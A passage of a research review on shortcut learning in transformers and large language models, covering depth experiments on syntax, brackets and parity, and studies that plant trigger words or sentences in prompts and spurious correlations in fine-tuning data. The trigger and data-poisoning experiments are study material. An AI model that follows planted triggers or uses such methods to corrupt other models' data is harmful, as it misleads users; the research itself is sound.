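| 2 | 9.9 | 29.9 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 59.3 | 89.8 | 72.4 |
| 6 | 74.1 | 49.4 | 18.8 | 75.1 |
| 8 | – | 91.9 | 84.3 | 75.2 |
| 16 | – | 93.2 | 87.2 | 76.3 |
| 32 | – | 94.8 | 90.2 | 78.8 |

On COGS, most of the accuracy gain from adding layers comes from the first 4 to 6. On the other two tasks without a surface rule, accuracy levels off after 2 to 4 layers. Extra layers on COGS help with familiar words in new roles but hardly help with new sentence structures.

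Results on passivization are less regular. The deepest models do far better than the shallowest, but scores in the largest family fall from 89.8% with 4 layers to 18.8% with 6, then recover at greater depths. Each score comes from a single run, so the dip may only reflect an unlucky seed. Still, a model with 5 layers and 41 million weights scored 89.9%, while one with 2 layers and nine times as many weights scored 13.6%.

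The one-layer models could have scored 0% without following the surface rule. An output counts as correct only if every word is right, so other mistakes could also produce that score.

Deeper models were also better at predicting text, which might by itself explain why they did better after fine-tuning. Petty and colleagues therefore fine-tuned deeper models from earlier in pretraining, when they predicted text only as well as a shallower model did at the end. On COGS, the deeper models still did better, up to about six layers. Depth therefore seems to help on that task beyond what better text prediction explains.

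### Medium depths when training from scratch

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on question formation and tense inflection, so the models could not learn grammar from pretraining before seeing the task. They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers at a width of 512, using ten seeds for each depth, and counted the seeds that ever passed 80% on the test sentences.

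Models of medium depth did best on both tasks. Most seeds succeeded at the best depth, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Earlier studies had reported that ordinary transformers fail this kind of test, but they used either 1 to 3 layers or 12.

The earlier studies had also stopped training too soon. In the experiments by Murty and colleagues, the training loss was flat after about 10,000 steps, but accuracy on the test sentences kept rising long afterwards. Stopping based on ordinary accuracy would have left average accuracy on question formation below 40% at the best depth. By the end of training, after 300,000 steps, it was nearly 90%. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking. Tu and colleagues saw a milder version when BERT kept improving on HANS after its accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

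It is less clear why the deepest models fail. Murty and colleagues argue that poor optimisation is not the cause, because models of every depth reached about the same training loss. But the successful models switched to the intended rule long after their loss had flattened, so the 10-layer models might also have switched with more training. The deeper models also have more weights, so the decline could be an effect of size rather than depth.

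Murty and colleagues estimated how closely a transformer's internal computation resembles that of a network that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The resemblance was greatest at the depth that did best on the test. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention did not distinguish the successful depths from the others.

Average scores can hide how depth affects individual models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models on question formation from 80 random seeds at each depth, for twice as many steps. With 3 layers, scores clustered around 70%, and few models reached 100%. With 6 layers, most models reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The extra layers made models apply one rule more consistently, but in a minority of seeds it was the surface rule.

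Depth is also not enough if the training data are unsuitable. The usual dataset for question formation includes a second task, in which the model copies a statement. Some of these statements have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Qin and colleagues kept the depth at 6 layers and changed only the statements to be copied. When no statement had such a clause, the models trained from all 50 random seeds failed to learn the intended rule for questions. When every statement had one, the models strongly favoured the intended rule.

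These statements may help because a model must track which verb belongs to which subject to predict them well. They are not counterexamples to the surface rule, since the model never turns them into questions. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) likewise reports that on training data with little variety, transformers did not learn the intended rule at any depth tested. With more than 4 layers, they began to show no preference for either rule.

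### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler version of the same choice in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or not. The intended rule requires brackets to nest properly, as in "(())", while the surface rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but did not nest properly, as in ")(", so a model that only counts gets all of them wrong.

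The models had 1, 2 or 3 layers, with 90 models at each depth, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. None of the one-layer models learned to check nesting. Of these 90 models, 61 scored 0% on the test strings, which means they counted brackets. Another 18 followed a rule that does not even fit the training data. On the test strings, they accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, which gave them about 55% accuracy.

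None of the two-layer models scored 0%, and only 2% of them scored below 20%. The three-layer models varied most, with 20 of them scoring below 10%. Fifteen two-layer models and 13 three-layer models scored at least 90%. The two-layer models therefore tended most strongly towards nesting, a pattern similar to the one Murty and colleagues found with far deeper models.

Li and colleagues also report that width had no significant effect, but by width they mean the number of attention heads (2 or 4), which share a fixed vector of length 64, so changing it leaves the parameter count the same. Adding layers increases the count from 53,000 with one layer to 103,000 with two and 153,000 with three, so these results do not separate the effect of depth from that of size.

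A penalty on large weights pushed two-layer models towards the nesting rule but one-layer and three-layer models towards the counting rule. With the strongest penalty, all the two-layer models learned the nesting rule. If the penalty favours whichever rule is simpler for the network, the simpler rule depends on the network's depth.

### Parity with a shortcut that sometimes fails

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) put counterexamples back into the training data. Each input is five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. In one task, the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even, and in another it is whether the first number is. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right label in the 16,384 training examples.

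They trained transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads, using 30 seeds for each setting. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on all 2,048 test examples, and a model counted as having learned the true rule if it got every example right at any point. The table shows the percentage of seeds that met this criterion.

| Model | Largest number, shortcut right 50% | 70% | 90% | First number, shortcut right 50% | 70% | 90% |
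|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 | 0 | 67 | 77 |

One-layer models nearly always got stuck on a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Surprisingly, the same shortcut made two-layer models more likely to learn the true rule. They still learned the shortcut first, and their accuracy on counterexamples to it fell towards zero before recovering. The recovery came after a few hundred passes through the data in some seeds and after more than 10,000 in others.

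With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 models with two layers and two heads reached 100% at some point, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to roughly the score the shortcut alone would give.

Chou and Hoang propose an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it gets the ordinary examples right with confidence, so their gradients shrink, while gradients from the counterexamples it still gets wrong stay large. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the gradient from counterexamples was about 9 times as large as that from ordinary examples in the model with one layer and one head, and about 17 times as large in the model with two layers and two heads. Chou and Hoang suggest that the gradient from counterexamples reorganises the attention in two-layer models, where the second layer has room for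 the true rule while the first keeps the shortcut.

A short calculation shows why the larger gradient can't be the whole explanation. Let g_s be the average gradient on ordinary examples, g_c the average gradient on counterexamples, and r the share of ordinary examples. Training follows the sum

r × g_s + (1 − r) × g_c.

When a model stops improving, this sum is close to zero, and therefore

g_c ≈ −(r / (1 − r)) × g_s.

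For r = 0.9, any model stuck on the shortcut must have a gradient on counterexamples that is 9 times as large as the gradient on the other examples and points in the opposite direction. There are one-ninth as many counterexamples, so the two groups' total gradients cancel. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.8 in the model with one layer and one head, and the directions were almost exactly opposite. For r = 0.7, the formula gives 2.33 and they measured 2.37.

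In two-layer models, the two gradients ended up nearly at right angles in the seeds that learned the true rule, but still mostly opposed each other in the other seeds. This suggests that a second layer gives training more ways to fix errors on the counterexamples without doing worse on the ordinary examples. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their measurements are correlations and that they did not intervene on the gradients.

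At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, so it can't have caused the failures there. The models must have had trouble learning the true rule at all. Whether a sum is odd depends on all five numbers, and in balanced data no single number helps predict the answer. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, a model can start by learning whether one number is odd, which is also a step towards the full answer.

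Some of Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this reading. They scored how well the attention heads' output separated odd from even numbers, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. At the point where attention most strongly favoured the largest number, models with two layers and two heads scored 0.80 with the 90% shortcut and 0.29 with balanced data. In an easier version with numbers from 0 to 10, the same kind of model learned the true rule in all 10 seeds even with balanced data. If the shortcut helps because it is part of the true computation, the result may not carry over to shortcuts such as the background in Waterbirds, which has nothing to do with the bird's shape.

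This is also a reason not to treat the result as evidence against balancing data in general. Chou and Hoang did not test subsampling or reweighting, and subsampling worked well for the large image classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained.

The advantage of two layers disappears in another version of the task, where the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 and the shortcut is the remainder when the largest number is divided by 3. A useless shortcut would be right a third of the time. When the shortcut was right half the time, models with one layer and one head learned the true rule in 15 of 30 seeds. The best result for any two-layer model, however often the shortcut was right, was 8 of 30. The one-layer model also did better with a stronger weight penalty, learning the true rule in 11 of 30 seeds, compared with at most 1 of 30 for two-layer models.

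The larger number of possible answers does not explain the reversal. When the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, two-layer models succeeded in 80% to 93% of seeds, as long as the shortcut's accuracy was clearly above or below one third. The best one-layer result was 37%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal and call it the clearest limit on their finding about depth.

### Why the intended rule may need several layers

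A transformer's layers run one after another, so a later layer can use what an earlier one has computed. This could matter in the bracket task. The model needs only one layer to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, because it can attend equally to every symbol from the end of the string. To check nesting, it must detect whether closing brackets outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. One layer can compute a running count of opening minus closing brackets at each position, but only a later layer can check whether any of those counts is negative.

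| String | Running count | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no |

The trained models are consistent with this. Li and colleagues found attention heads that single out the positions where the count is negative, or those where it is not, but found none in a first layer. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But models do not always use these heads to apply the rule, since forcing some models to attend equally to all positions made them more accurate on the test strings.

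Question formation has a similar structure. Finding the first auxiliary requires only the order of the words. To find the main auxiliary, a model must first group "who doesn't sing" with "my unicorn", then look for the auxiliary outside that phrase. Mueller and Linzen suggest that lower layers represent small phrases and higher layers combine them. That would explain why adding layers helped more than widening them, since a wider layer can compute more at once, but building on those results takes another layer.

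Other tasks also seem to have a minimum depth. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) reports that one-layer transformers could memorise data but did no better than guessing on tests of reasoning and generalisation. Two layers were enough for those tests, and a harder test needed three. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers. One-layer models failed at every width, although they were perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training.

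In other cases, a shallow model may only learn more slowly. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) studies transformers trained on number sequences generated by different rules. In two-layer models, a simple classifier could identify a sequence's rule from the second layer, but was near chance when using the first. One-layer models still learned to generalise, but needed many more passes through the data.

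The parity task shows that the argument does not explain every benefit of depth. A third of the models with one layer and one head learned the true rule when the shortcut was uninformative, so one layer is enough to compute it. The same models failed when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, so having only one layer affected which rule they learned in training rather than which rules they could represent.

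The argument also doesn't explain why models get worse once they have enough layers, as the three-layer bracket models and the 10-layer models of Murty and colleagues did. A network with enough layers can compute both rules, so the outcome depends on its bias toward one or the other. A bias toward shortcuts that grows with depth, like the one Hermann and colleagues measured on a task that needed no hidden layers, would produce this decline. To test whether this explains the failures of very deep transformers, researchers would need to vary model depth and the number of steps in the intended rule in the same experiment. If it does, the best depth should rise with the number of steps.

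## Shortcuts planted in the prompts of language models

In-context learning can put a large language model in the same position as the small transformers, because the solved examples in its prompt may fit two rules. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in such examples and concluded that larger models rely on them more, but their results only partly support this. It is also debatable whether following a planted rule is a fault, since a model can follow it only by learning from its prompt.

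### Trigger words and sentences

Tang and colleagues gave each model four solved examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added a trigger to the end of every example that had one particular label. The trigger was either a common word (they give it as "water" in one place and "movie" in another) or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test items with the other label. A model that follows the trigger instead of judging sentiment gets these items wrong. The drop here is accuracy without triggers minus accuracy with the trigger in both the prompt and the test items.

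Two controls suggest that the drop comes from the link between trigger and label. Adding triggers only to the prompt changed the accuracy of the OPT models by less than 5 points, and adding them only to the test items changed it by less than 4.

The experiment tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT on two datasets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR), one of product reviews (CR) and one of offensive posts (OLID). The figures below are averages of the published OPT results over the four datasets.

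| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, word | Accuracy with word | Drop, sentence | Accuracy with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 75.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 77.3 | 30.9 | 51.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 77.4 | 29.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 71.1 | 32.9 | 57.1 |

With a trigger word, the inverse scaling comes almost entirely from OPT-13B. The three smaller models show no clear trend, although the largest of them has five times as many weights as the smallest. With a trigger sentence, the average drop barely changes with model size, and the two larger models are more accurate on the triggered items than the two smaller ones.

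The average is flat, but the results differ between datasets. OPT-13B's drop with the sentence is the largest on both sets of film reviews and on the offensive posts, by 3 to 11 points, but the smallest on the product reviews, by almost 15 points.

The number of examples may also have put OPT-13B at a disadvantage. The main experiment used four. When Tang and colleagues varied the number on SST-2, OPT-13B had its largest drop with four examples, while the three smaller OPT models had theirs with two.

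The effect of size looks larger for GPT-2, but partly because the base model is guessing, with a score between 50% and 52% on the clean reviews. When the trigger is a word, accuracy drops by an average of 1.0 points for GPT-2 base and 33.7 for GPT-2 large. The base model's small drop means that it learned neither to judge sentiment nor to follow the trigger word. It did learn to follow a trigger sentence on the product reviews, where its accuracy fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-2 large also relies on the trigger word more than any of the OPT models, all of which are bigger.

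Tang and colleagues also report inverse scaling on information extraction, but their results for OPT show the opposite. One task was to find the director's name in a question about a film. The trigger was on both sides of the director's name in the prompt, but around an actor's name in the test. The other task was to find a departure date. Averaged over the two tasks, the drop with a trigger word shrinks with model size, from 11.5 points for OPT-1.3B to 8.4, 6.5 and 4.7 for the larger models.

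The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites this experiment, among others, as evidence that larger language models are more prone to shortcuts. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one 13-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to a trigger word in classification than smaller models in the same family.

### Is following a planted rule a fault?

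The trigger appears in every example with one label and in none with the other, so the planted rule fits all four examples. But the labels "positive" and "negative" suggest that the task is about sentiment, so a person would probably ignore the trigger. A model that gives more weight to the pattern in the examples than to the usual meaning of the labels will follow the trigger, but the same tendency lets it learn an unfamiliar task.

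Experiments with flipped labels measure this tendency without a shortcut. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. They gave 16 examples per label and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully learns the swap scores close to 0%. Small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Low accuracy here means that the model learned from the prompt, whereas Tang and colleagues count low accuracy as a failure.

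Training matters as well as size. In the same study, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions (fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions) never fell below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability at every model size tested.

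Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found the same trend with size in four Qwen3 base models. They used prompts with twelve examples and label words that had a natural meaning, such as "animal" and "food", and ran each prompt with the labels both in place and swapped. The margin is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model finds the label that fits the examples than the other one. From the two margins they computed

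part that follows the examples: R = (natural margin + swapped margin) / 2

part that follows the meaning of the words: P = (natural margin − swapped margin) / 2.

| Qwen3 model | R | P | Swapped margin (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow with size, so a larger model still responds to what the words mean, but the part that follows the examples grows faster. At 8 billion weights, the swapped margin corresponds to a preference of nearly three to one for the label that fits the examples.

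Qwen3-8B follows swapped labels, but GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did not, which is a reason to doubt any fixed size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't, but the study's main measure is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible. The accuracies are more informative. With eight swapped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on SST-2, compared with 92.5% when the examples had their correct labels. It had abandoned the labels' usual meanings about half the time without reliably learning the new ones.

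### A theory of why larger models use more of the prompt

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, derived a similar effect for a transformer with one simplified attention layer that learns linear regression from its prompt. They represent model size by r, the rank of the attention matrix. For each direction in the inputs, the model multiplies the direction's average association with the labels in the prompt by a weight. After ideal pretraining, this weight is

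N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + Λ) for the r directions with the most variance, and 0 for all others.

N is the number of examples in each pretraining prompt, λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i, and Λ is the total variance. Suppose there are two directions with variances of 10 and 1, and N is 20. A model of rank 1 gives them weights of 0.09 and 0, while a model of rank 2 gives them 0.09 and 0.63. The smaller model can't use the second direction, however well that direction fits the prompt.

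Shi and colleagues conclude that small models resist noise in the prompt because they ignore minor features, whereas larger models use more features and are easier to distract. By the same reasoning, a larger model would be more likely to use a planted trigger if the trigger lay along a direction that mattered little in pretraining. The same is true of a useful feature of an unfamiliar task, and under this theory a larger model cannot tell the two apart when both fit the examples.

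Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that models learn from examples in the prompt to predict a text's label from its length. Well-chosen examples could also counteract a length bias that a model had acquired in fine-tuning.

Training a model to ignore misleading cues in its prompt can also make it ignore helpful ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four methods to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a hint. All four reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

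### Which feature models choose when the examples are ambiguous

Models may treat natural features differently from artificial cues such as triggers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts of 16 examples in which two natural features predicted the label equally well. The labels were 0 and 1, which gave no hint about the task. In one case, every review labelled 1 was positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 was negative and about a restaurant. In the test reviews, such as positive ones about restaurants, the two features predicted different labels, so GPT-3's answers showed which feature it was using.

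On reviews, GPT-3 had a clear bias toward sentiment over length, final punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". On pairs of sentences, the original model, davinci, tended to use surface features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 tended to follow the intended task. The researchers left out smaller models because these often did no better than guessing on inference tasks, so the experiment can't show whether these biases change with size. It does show that a very large model doesn't always use the shallower of two rules that fit its prompt.

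They also tried to steer the models towards the intended feature. Excluding the reviews, where the models already preferred the intended feature, davinci chose it in 39.5% of cases and text-davinci-002 in 59.1%.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Label words that name the intended feature | +11.9 | +7.1 |
| An instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 |
| An explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 |
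| Examples that fit only the intended rule | +12.9 | +9.4 |

Putting counterexamples in the prompt (last row) is the in-context version of adding them to a training set, and it helps both models. An instruction helps only the instruction-tuned model. Prompts like those of Tang and colleagues contain neither counterexamples nor an explanation of the task, so much depends on which features the model tends to use by default.

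### Correct examples that mislead

Other evidence for inverse scaling comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on its winning entries, has a category for prompts whose examples are correct but misleading. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the result. In all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the model could answer from the result alone. This shortcut gives the wrong answer to the final question, where a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Repetitive Algebra, the other task in this category, puts a simple algebra question after solved examples that follow a misleading pattern.

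According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on both tasks starts near chance and falls below it once training uses about 10²² arithmetic operations. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion weights, the largest of which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as models grew and then rose again at larger sizes, while accuracy on Repetitive Algebra rose throughout.

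Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task". In their explanation, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task and so answer wrongly, and the largest models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the difference between the two GPT-2 models, where the smaller one guesses and the larger one follows the trigger.

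It also suggests that the OPT experiment stopped at too small a model. The largest OPT model, with 175 billion weights, took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations to train. If OPT-13B was trained on the same amount of text, it took about 13/175 of that, or 2.3 × 10²². This is close to the point at which the two contest tasks began to mislead models, so the larger drop of OPT-13B may be in the falling part of a U-shaped curve.

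*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most of the reasoning models it covers have near-perfect accuracy on the contest tasks Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, whether they reason briefly or at length. Misleading examples of this kind are therefore no longer a problem that grows with capability. A trigger in the prompt of a current model could still be one, but nobody appears to have repeated the trigger experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

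### Model size and prompting in the Shortcut Suite

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that larger models rely on shortcuts more. Its Shortcut Suite contains ordinary MNLI pairs, the three categories of HANS, and MNLI pairs altered with negations, repeated filler phrases or biblical style. The shortcuts are in the test questions, not planted in the prompt, so a model's preference for them may come from its training. The prompt contains either no examples or three random ones from MNLI. In half of the conditions, the model must also write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

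The table gives accuracy for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, averaged over the three HANS categories. The first number in each cell is accuracy on true entailments and the second is accuracy on non-entailments, where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 70.1 / 37.3 | 98.2 / 16.3 | 68.8 / 43.1 |
| Three examples | 58.6 / 56.0 | 92.4 / 24.3 | 99.8 / 2.8 |
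| No examples, written reasoning | 65.8 / 40.7 | 55.4 / 57.7 | 72.0 / 46.6 |
| Three examples, written reasoning | 70.9 / 38.2 | 65.7 / 40.3 | 75.0 / 52.9 |

Only one of the four conditions shows steady inverse scaling. With three examples and no written reasoning, the 70B model labels nearly every HANS pair an entailment. It still labels 57.8% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, well above the 33% that a constant answer would get, so something in the HANS pairs, most likely the overlap, must be prompting the entailment label. Without examples, the 13B model is the worst on non-entailments and the 70B model is the best. The 13B model also tends to answer "entailment" on ordinary MNLI pairs, so part of its failure is a general bias toward that answer.

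Larger models are no longer at a disadvantage when the models write out their reasoning. With three examples, written reasoning raises the 70B model's score on non-entailments from 2.8% to 52.9% and makes it the best of the three models on both labels. Its weights are the same with and without reasoning, so its near-total failure without reasoning does not show that it lacks the ability to resist the shortcut.

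The choice of examples also affects accuracy. Three examples from MNLI cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on lexical overlap non-entailments from 83.8% to 38.7%, while examples from the shortcut datasets themselves raised it to 90.3%. Compared with no examples, those from the shortcut datasets lowered accuracy on non-entailments in the subsequence and constituent categories but raised accuracy on entailments in all three categories. Averaged over both labels and all categories, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.0% without examples, 58.8% with MNLI examples and 72.0% with examples from the shortcut datasets, although Yuan and colleagues describe the last kind of prompt as still worse than no examples.

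Yuan and colleagues again report that the larger Llama 3 model does worse on some non-entailments. Without examples, the 8B model averages 59.2% accuracy on them and the 70B model averages 49.3%. But the 70B model does better on entailments by almost as much, so the two are nearly equal when averaged over both labels, at 71.5% for the 8B model and 71.0% for the 70B model. With written reasoning, the 70B model scores higher, at 75.1% compared with 69.4%.

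A smaller test on sentiment contradicts the claim of inverse scaling more directly. Adding an irrelevant phrase with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to SST-2 reviews lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 8.0 points at 7B, 4.1 at 13B and 0.7 at 70B.

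## Shortcuts that large language models carry over from training

A shortcut learned in training can affect any prompt, whereas a trigger planted in a prompt affects only that one. The learned shortcut is also harder to find, because few developers publish their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for such shortcuts by deleting words a reader would need and measuring the remaining accuracy. Two of their models had the same training data, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of size among large language models.

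### Inference without nouns

Researchers deleted every noun from sentence pairs in two inference datasets, MNLI and ANLI, and asked models to label each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. ANLI's annotators tried to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, so its hypotheses alone reveal less about the correct label. A simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis is right on 54.3% of MNLI but only 42% to 43% of ANLI, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

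The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps. If c is the accuracy of guessing,

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − c) / (accuracy with nouns − c).

Deleting nouns also pushes many models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the complete pairs. Where a model's answer scores are available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs before picking the highest. The correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22% to 49%. After correction, deleting nouns lowers the MNLI accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training data, from 90.8% to 73.3%, so it keeps 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70%.

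| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI, R | ANLI accuracy | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The accuracy columns are for complete pairs, without the correction. The R values for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok are also uncorrected.

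The larger OLMo 3 has more than four times as many weights as the smaller one and is 10 points more accurate on complete ANLI pairs. Yet both models keep almost the same share of their accuracy without nouns, and the five-point difference in that share on ANLI could be sampling error. The model family matters more. Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B are about the same size but differ by 16 points on MNLI. Their developers used different data and different post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Data and post-training usually vary along with size when researchers compare models from different developers.

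Two other results suggest that the larger OLMo 3 uses cues in the hypothesis slightly more. With the premise deleted, it keeps 39% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, compared with 32% for the smaller model. Deleting nouns also lowers its accuracy by 7.5 points less on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on other pairs, compared with a difference of 4.0 points for the smaller model. But on newly written pairs in MNLI's style, this difference is larger for the smaller model, at 17.8 points compared with 10.9. These results don't show a consistent effect of size.

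R is also a limited measure of reliance because it reflects what a model can do when information is missing. A model that uses a cue in that situation might ignore it when the sentences are complete, so two models with equal R may not do equally well on a challenge set such as HANS.

### New test items that no model had seen

MNLI has been public for years, so a model might recognise its examples even without the nouns. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that the study did not test wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples in 168 pairs, and avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions, in 148. The other 52 pairs each match a sentence from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with one from the current version. Volunteers labelled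 the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those where the labels agreed.

All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without cues (37% to 57%). The order reversed when the researchers left in only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not" and "never". The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% of their accuracy on MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. The cues in MNLI-style hypotheses explain both results, and memorisation can't, since the pairs were new.

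The evidence on MNLI also counts against memorisation. The researchers searched a public corpus used to train an earlier OLMo model and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MNLI. If having seen the text protected accuracy, accuracy should have held up better on ANLI than on MNLI when nouns were removed, but it held up far worse. Accuracy also fell about as much on examples whose premises were in the corpus as on the others.

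Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to missing words reflects the benchmark more than the model. Every language model got at least 93% of the complete pairs without cues right, which supports this conclusion. The models can evidently draw the inference without a cue, but we can't tell from MNLI which method they use when a cue is available. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because most of the new pairs had only one human label and the hypotheses without cues were longer.

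*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture from other annotators, supports the same view. It reports that Gemma-3-27B had an F1 score of 87 on the normal test set but 24 without the premises, where random guessing would give about 33. (F1 combines precision and recall and penalises a model for favouring one label.) A model of this size therefore doesn't find usable cues in every set of hypotheses.

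A high R can come from prior knowledge rather than a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages. With the passages deleted, OLMo 3 7B kept 64% of its above-chance performance and OLMo 3 32B kept 77%. The larger model probably kept more because it knows more biology. Without a check for prior knowledge, a researcher could mistake its higher R for heavier reliance on shortcuts.

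### Shortcuts planted in fine-tuning data

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data and see which models learn it. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. The shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, for instance, the correct answers to questions about a passage contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct response to every affected question was "no answer".

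Each model was trained in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the correct answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a correct answer to a rejected one, and KTO, a related method, trains it on answers marked as good or bad. The table gives accuracy when 10% and then 90% of the data is affected.

| Task and shortcut | Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
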